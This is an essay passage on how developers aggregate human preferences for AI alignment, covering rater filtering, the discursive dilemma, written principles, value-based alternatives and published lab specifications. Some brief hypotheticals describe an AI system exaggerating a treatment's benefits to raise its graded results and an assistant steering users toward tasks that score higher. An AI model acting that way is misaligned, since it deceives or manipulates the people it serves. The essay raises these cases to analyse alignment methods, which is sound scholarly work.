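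One reason is that most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A filter for erratic answers will miss them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on subjective tasks, whereas dropping six of thirteen removes 46%.

A retest is fairer in one respect, because it compares a rater's answers with her own earlier answers rather than with the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their measure of consistency, which is some evidence that filtering on it wouldn't exclude a particular social group. Filtering can still favour one side of a question, since the more consistent raters in the same data also judged requests more harshly.

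Whether the researcher can acceptably drop the six depends on what the ratings are for. If the thirteen are estimating which reply states the law correctly, ignoring unreliable estimates wrongs nobody. If they are choosing a rule that the chatbot will apply to them, each has a claim to be counted, just as a voter's ballot counts even if she gave a pollster two different answers. A failed retest is a good reason to doubt that a ranking records what a person wants, but it doesn't justify giving her less say. The researcher could ask her again with a clearer question and let her abstain if she has no view.

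Equal weight isn't the only defensible rule either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most exposed to a harm might get priority in judging it, partly because they often know more about it. For the chatbot, that could mean giving tenants extra weight because they are the ones affected, and tenants who fail a retest are affected as much as those who pass.

### Why the order of steps matters

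Suppose the six changed their rankings because they weren't sure what "escrow" meant. If the researcher explains the word before the first round, they rank C, B, A both times and pass the retest. All thirteen stay, and pooling their rankings gives B. If she takes the same two steps in the opposite order, she filters out the six before explaining the word, and A wins.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. That seems right. Their scheme recommends excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, but improving the question when people construct their preferences on the spot. Researchers should therefore try to improve the question before they exclude anyone.

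Discussion also makes it harder to decide when to filter. Filtering beforehand removes six of the seven people who could explain the case for C, so the group might never draft D. Filtering afterwards, by comparing answers from before and after the discussion, counts people as unreliable if they were persuaded. This filter would have dropped well over 100 participants in the Australian deliberative poll on the monarchy because they changed their minds. Both rounds of a retest therefore need to take place before the discussion, or both after it.

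Voting early can also limit what a group discusses. If the organisers pool the rankings and discard the lowest-scoring reply before anyone talks, they discard A, whose practical steps were the starting point for D.

Even after a discussion, the group has to decide what to vote on. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy leaves this open. People could debate the reasons and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the reasons and let the result settle the conclusion, and these two procedures can give opposite answers.

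### When principles and cases conflict

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that the chatbot should give the tenant an explanation instead of a referral if and only if two principles both hold: that a chatbot may explain the law without a lawyer, and that it may help people take legal risks.

| | May explain the law? | May help people take legal risks? | Explanation better than referral? |
|---|---|---|---|
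| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each principle and a different majority rejects what follows from them together. This is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but only a minority may find both and so hold him liable.

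In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, gives everyone the same weight and treats every question the same way. They also give a case in which majority votes on separate conditions lead to a result that nobody wants. Three workers who own a company agree to give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, so the majority judgments favour the sacrifice, but all three workers oppose it because each rejects a different condition.

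Methods based on written principles resemble the first two columns of the table, and methods based on output labels resemble the last. A developer will train the chatbot to explain if she asks Ana, Ben and Chloe to vote on principles and then has a model apply them, but to refer if she asks them which reply is better. In both cases, she could truthfully say that she had followed the majority.

List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* sets out the case for each procedure. Voting on principles gives the group reasons that it can state publicly and apply consistently. Voting on cases lets people agree on what to do when they can't agree on why. For example, a legislature might unanimously want to protect a natural habitat, even though a majority rejects each proposed reason, whether religious, scientific or economic. Principles have an advantage for a chatbot that has to handle unforeseen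 questions, because they extend to new cases. But a principle that most people accept in the abstract may have consequences they would reject.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much the dilemma matters in practice. If three people were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on two principles, the dilemma would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the dilemma disappears if people can be ordered so that, for every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. No ordering of Ana, Ben and Chloe meets this condition for all three columns.

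Human labels do conflict with stated principles in real datasets, though not always for this reason. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project and had GPT-4o judge which of two replies each principle favoured. They looked at pairs where at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it. Human labels favoured the other reply in 28.9% of such pairs in a harmlessness dataset from Anthropic, and in 14.4% in another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which is too strong, because the annotators were guided by a different list of principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of the 21.

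A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same list to pairs of replies. In one, a language model read all the principles and chose a reply. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the reply that most principles favoured won. The two methods chose the same reply only 73% of the time, or 78% after the researchers improved the principles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the constitution itself, including its tie-breakers, as something that must be chosen collectively.

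Inferring principles from labels is no more reliable. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes an annotator who compared two replies to the nonsense message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" She chose the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive. From her choice alone, one might infer that she values detail.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests asking people to choose principles and then decide sample cases generated from them, which would show how people interpret the principles. Ana, Ben and Chloe would discover their contradiction before anyone trained a model. They would still have to decide whether to revise a principle or accept a result that two of them dislike.

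### Four recurring mismatches

Several of these problems arise when developers apply a method to a kind of preference it wasn't designed for. For example, some use Harsanyi's theorem, which makes social value a weighted sum of individual utilities, to justify adding up judgments of quality. The thirteen people may have ranked the replies by clarity or completeness, and perhaps none of them rents a home. Their pooled scores would then measure how good the replies seem, not how well tenants will fare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled labels can cause harm that the labels don't reflect.

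A developer can reply that she doesn't need the theorem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule a system uses to combine labels from the standard by which we should judge the results. A crude rule may serve tenants well, and careful outsiders may be better judges of legal advice than a tenant who is cold and angry. This defence is good if somebody checks what happens to the tenants. Ratings can't replace that check. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people were fairly satisfied at first with an assistant that, on average, left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

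Developers also often treat disagreement as error. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which presents a dataset for training reward models on text, images and other media, reports removing 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects that removing dissenting annotators or labels raises agreement scores, so a high score may reflect those removals.

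In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what is lost by picking a single winning reply. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysians judged which of three replies were acceptable. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues think such replies can reflect different but valid viewpoints. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

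The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The figure therefore shows that people readily accepted more than one reply, but not that different viewpoints were the reason. The participants' written explanations are better evidence of why they did so.

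Removing disagreement is easiest to defend when there is a right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines from disagreement that arises when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Omni-Reward's annotators judged each pair by a stated criterion, so many of their disagreements may have been of the first kind. The 7–6 split over the tenant's question is of the second kind if it reflects different views about how much risk a chatbot should help a tenant take.

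A more serious mistake is to present corrected preferences as consent. Suppose researchers decide that the four people who favour A would have put C first if they had known how often tenants are evicted. They change those four rankings and announce that 11 of the 13 people chose C. Correcting the rankings may well be reasonable, because following an uninformed choice exactly could defeat the purpose of the person who made it, as with the visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way before crossing.

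But this defence supports acting for the four people's benefit, not claiming that they agree. Gabriel notes that a democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which goes beyond showing that the principle is justified. Only the four can give that endorsement. It would be easy to show them the eviction figures and ask them to rank the replies again, though some might still choose A.

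Even real agreement can go out of date. The year after the group adopts D and the developer trains it into the chatbot, the advice service may close or the city may change its eviction rules. The thirteen's reasons for accepting D would then no longer hold. It still makes sense to keep a settled rule for a while, because tenants need to know what to expect and constantly reopening the rule favours people with time to attend meetings.

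Changing one decision can also make it inconsistent with others. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, it must respect those decisions or revise one of them. This is a stronger reason to review related rules together, on a known date, than to leave them alone. If the developer records the reasons for D, she will also know which changes should trigger an earlier review.

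### What to state about a preference

Anyone who says that a system follows "people's preferences" should state five facts. The table gives them for the original thirteen rankings, assuming that the thirteen raters were contractors.

| Fact | In this case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | Thirteen contractors, none of them tenants, including anyone later dropped | Dropping six changes the winner |
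| Over what | Three replies to one question | D was not an option, and nobody voted on principles |
| Elicited how | A full ranking, with no discussion and "escrow" unexplained | Some answers changed on a retest |
| Comparable or not | No, since rankings don't show how much each person cares | The six who prefer A and B to C may have more at stake than the seven who don't |
| Meant to justify | Choosing a reply to test with tenants | A rule binding all tenants would need their participation or some other source of authority |

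The second fact should cover the prompts as well as the replies. Dai and Fleisig point out that developers often pick the prompts by hand, so a ranking of answers about rent may be weak evidence of what the same people would want from answers about debt or divorce.

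## Proposals to align AI with something other than preferences

However carefully a developer states whose preferences a system follows, she may still be wrong to make it follow preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word "preferentist" for four claims that are common in alignment research:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
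- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
- A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

Few researchers defend all four claims as a single theory, but most alignment methods rely on at least two of them. Biased choices and conflicting rankings are already problems for these claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even one clear-headed person may hold values that don't fit on a single scale.

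### A small improvement that settles nothing

In one example, a person is torn between political freedom at home and material security abroad, and a bonus of $100 a year for emigrating doesn't settle the choice. If she were indifferent between the two options, the bonus would make her prefer to emigrate. It doesn't, so her preferences leave the two options unranked.

No utility function can represent this gap. If staying and emigrating get equal numbers, the bonus tips the balance, and if they get unequal numbers, she has a preference that she denies having. Scoring each value separately avoids the problem:

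| | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 2 |
| Emigrate | 1 | 9 |
| Emigrate with the bonus | 1 | 9.1 |

An engineer who needs a single reward has to weigh freedom against security. With equal weights, staying and emigrating both average 5, and the bonus of $100 a year raises emigrating to 5.05, so the system would advise the woman to leave her country. With 60% of the weight on freedom, it would advise her to stay. In both cases the advice depends on the engineer's weights, though the woman herself hasn't decided how freedom compares with security.

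One alternative is to count an option as better only if it scores higher under every weight in a reasonable range, such as 40% to 60% on freedom. Under this rule, neither staying nor emigrating counts as better, but the system would still recommend a third country that scored 7.9 for freedom and 9 for security. When no option is better under every weight, the system can explain the options without claiming that one is best.

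Defenders of complete preferences reply with another money pump. Suppose she has a place abroad with the bonus. She swaps it for staying at home, then swaps that for a place abroad without the bonus, because in each swap neither option is better. She ends up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Thornley (2023), which Petersen developed, that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. This works, but it makes her choices depend on her history as well as on her current options, which seems a smaller fault than inventing a preference for her.

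### One assistant, many tasks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some uses of a reward model. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to weigh cost against comfort, and a single score can record the result. They worry more about a general assistant that adds up its scores across tasks. If it scores 9 for helping with a recipe and 4 for helping with a tax return, it can raise its total by steering a user away from her taxes and towards cooking.

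One proposal for keeping an AI system from steering its user is to make the system's own preferences incomplete. The system would rank different ways of doing the tasks the user sets, but not one series of tasks against another, so it would have no reliable tendency to steer the user towards a particular series. Proponents acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

### Standards for a role

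Whereas Gabriel would align a system with moral values, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer narrower standards, suited to the system's job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who admits being unsure what a person wants, helps her think through a hard choice without making it for her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on her behalf.

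One proposal is that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows. This approach is contractualist, which means it justifies a rule by the agreement of people with different aims, or by the fact that none of them could reasonably reject it. For example, even if most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, a contractualist might give copyright holders a veto.

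They also think this approach is more realistic. A single system that maximised everyone's combined preferences would need a very powerful and impartial builder, but companies answer to investors and governments. Shared rules can work among largely self-interested developers if each gains from cooperating.

If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using rules they would hypothetically agree to, or letting each group run its own system where this would hardly affect outsiders. The second suggestion doesn't help when a system does serious harm to outsiders. The researchers accept that disputes over such harm could end in conflict or exploitation, and hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

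### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a way to collect people's values instead of their preferences. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. When someone picks a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, checking that it allows an intimate conversation expresses a value, but checking that it is open does not.

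A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If participants reply with a slogan, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. The card is more specific than "the AI should be fun", which Klingefjord and colleagues quote from Collective Constitutional AI.

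Participants then see two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. For instance, respect for the listener might explain when to put tact before blunt honesty. Each judgment adds an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one, and the arrows form a "moral graph". A developer could train a model on the cards that the arrows lead to.

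In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them as experts.

That is impressive agreement on such a subject, but participants approved only a process and a graph. The researchers left training for later work, so there were no answers from a trained model to judge. A language model also wrote the cards, and its wording may have made opposing views sound more compatible than they were. Judgments of wisdom can also form cycles, just as votes can, which would leave no card at the top. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that recording the context of each judgment can help with some of these cycles, since two values may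 each be wiser in different situations.

### Aligning companies and markets as well

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to institutions. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments. A person's wish for close relationships may become an engagement figure in a recommender system, daily active users in a company report and quarterly revenue in the market. Aligning the recommender with the company's goals would not make it serve that original wish.

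One argument against aligning AI with preference rankings is that they don't distinguish addiction from ambition when both lead to the same choice. Researchers also can't ask about every pair of options, so they need some idea of what people value before they can pick useful questions. These are good reasons not to treat preference data as neutral, though they don't show that the data are useless.

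Edelman and colleagues are equally critical of written principles. If a student asks a system that has been told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam, the system could follow that principle by supplying them, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record why something matters and how it relates to other values. The main example is the moral graph. An assistant with such a model might ask whether "healthy living" means enjoying physical activity or improving test results. A moderator might recognise when members of a minority are reclaiming a slur. Consumers might hire an intermediary that pays AI companies according to how well the consumers' lives go, judged by their own values.

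Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical" and list resistance to manipulation among the problems still to solve. Under the payment scheme, for example, a company paid for measured flourishing could gain by influencing the measurement or by making its customers easier to please.

### Requirements that override preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust negotiation either, because people who accept bribery could negotiate a rule that permits it. They would instead hold every system to a fixed "floor". A system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and consistent with the rule of law. Above the floor, it could adapt to local customs and to real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation.

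Some proposals make honesty a constraint on what an AI system may do. A system graded on results might learn to exaggerate the benefits of a treatment, because confident patients stick to it. If honesty were only one goal among several, a large enough benefit would justify the lie, whereas a constraint forbids it whatever the benefit. The system could still help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it could not invent a customer's testimonial.

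Kazeev and Phan argue that popular values can fall below the floor, citing a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections is common. This shows what people think happens, not what they want. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

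Kazeev and Phan's other examples fit the floor less well. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and more than 130 jurisdictions allow such punishment at home. Accuracy would require a system to report the evidence of harm, but it doesn't settle how much authority parents should have. Kazeev and Phan also want systems to refuse to endorse caste segregation and domestic violence. Yet they write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated". To exclude these practices reliably, they would need to add a principle about people's rights, which nobody can check against the facts the way they can check a date.

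### What the laboratories have written

AI companies already publish standards for their models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic replaced it in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution*, a long explanation of how the company wants Claude to weigh different considerations. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it has revised since February 2025. The table quotes *Claude's Constitution*, the February 2025 Model Spec as it appears in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), and a post by OpenAI about an updated version.

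| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What users want | Interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally"; respect decisions "within their own life and purview" | "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" |
| Their long-term interests | Give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user", "without being paternalistic or dishonest" | "politely push back" if a request "runs counter to the user's best interests" |
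| Limits on both | Safety, ethics and company guidelines generally take priority over helpfulness; a few absolute prohibitions | No "significant harm to the user or others" |

In ordinary cases, both companies want the model to object instead of overriding the user. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Anthropic wants it to voice its concerns and then attempt the fix she asked for. Anthropic also accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which makes her informed preferences the test. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills probably does.

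The documents leave the model to decide what counts as flourishing or significant harm in a given conversation. Anthropic generally favours judgment over strict rules, and concedes that this reduces "predictability, transparency, and evaluability" to some extent. It argues that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. This is plausible, but it doesn't address the objection by Edelman and colleagues that nobody can verify how a model will interpret a text in a new situation.

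Publishing a specification at least lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its maker's intentions. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that this gives people something concrete to "examine, question, and improve", and that the Spec has changed as the company learned more about "user preferences and needs". Preferences therefore still influence the Spec, but OpenAI decides how much.

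### The case for keeping preferences

Preferences give a user grounds to object to a system or company that claims to know what is good for her. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to promote human flourishing, warn that hidden assumptions about the good life can lead a system to push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They accept that some users will simply want a system that follows instructions.

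People who write standards for others can mistake their own tastes for requirements. Kazeev and Phan, for example, would let AI systems adapt to local conventions, except for imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". They are probably joking, but an American baker who wants her recipe in ounces isn't wrong about any fact.

Preferences are also easier to check. Another researcher can show the same two answers to a new group of people and find that 52% choose A, where the first study found 60%. Researchers found many of the known faults in preference data by asking again. A claim that one value is wiser than another, or that a product helps people flourish, is harder to test.

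People should also be free to like things without justifying them. Someone who wants to watch a silly film shouldn't have to explain how it contributes to living well. Klingefjord and colleagues' interview suits advice about abortion much better than advice about what to watch.

These are strong reasons to let people decide matters that mainly affect themselves, but they carry less weight when a system's answer affects others. Being easy to measure also doesn't make something the right thing to pursue.

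### Whether norms bring preferences back

A critic can object that norms still depend on preferences. People who negotiate a rule have to prefer some rules to others, and participants in the moral graph have to choose between cards. If their answers depend on wording or form cycles, these proposals face the same difficulties as aligning AI with preferences directly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on rules is much easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Drivers, for example, can agree to keep to one side of the road without agreeing where anyone should go. A person ranking ten possible replies has to compare 45 pairs, and the group then has to combine everyone's rankings. Accepting a rule against invented citations takes only one judgment, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about all the replies it allows.

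This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. People may accept a rule because it is vague, and then disagree about what it requires. As Ana, Ben and Chloe found, a majority can also accept each of two principles and reject what follows from them. Hypothetical agreement doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to predict what people would accept.

But the objection applies equally to systems that follow preferences. Before a developer can combine people's rankings, she has to decide whom to ask, what to ask and which voting rule to use. If she puts those decisions to a vote, she needs a rule for that vote too. Both approaches need some judgment from outside the approach itself, so the regress is not a reason to return to preferences alone.

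All of the alternatives still use preferences, and the table shows how each one does, whether as evidence of what people value, as a limit on what a system may impose, or as consent to its rules.

| Proposal | Evidence | Limit | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated role norms | What a user wants, and the values behind it | Her hard choices remain hers | Those affected must agree, or be such that they would |
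| Moral graph | Past choices show what people pay attention to | Slogans and mere means don't count as values | Participants judge which values are wiser |
| Full-stack alignment | Choices, once separated from habit and pressure | No single picture of a good life | People's own values guide contracts and public oversight |
| The floor | The user's goal determines what competence means | Applies only above the floor | Not required, though people may challenge the floor |
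| Laboratories' documents | Immediate wishes and deeper goals | Users decide about their own lives | Largely missing, since the company writes the rules and invites criticism |

Although the floor seems to depend least on consent, Kazeev and Phan defend it partly as what people aspire to when they think about "the AI they would actually want to encounter", which is an appeal to a preference. They also argue that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. That argument depends less on what people want from AI, but the floor's value still comes from the goals people happen to have.
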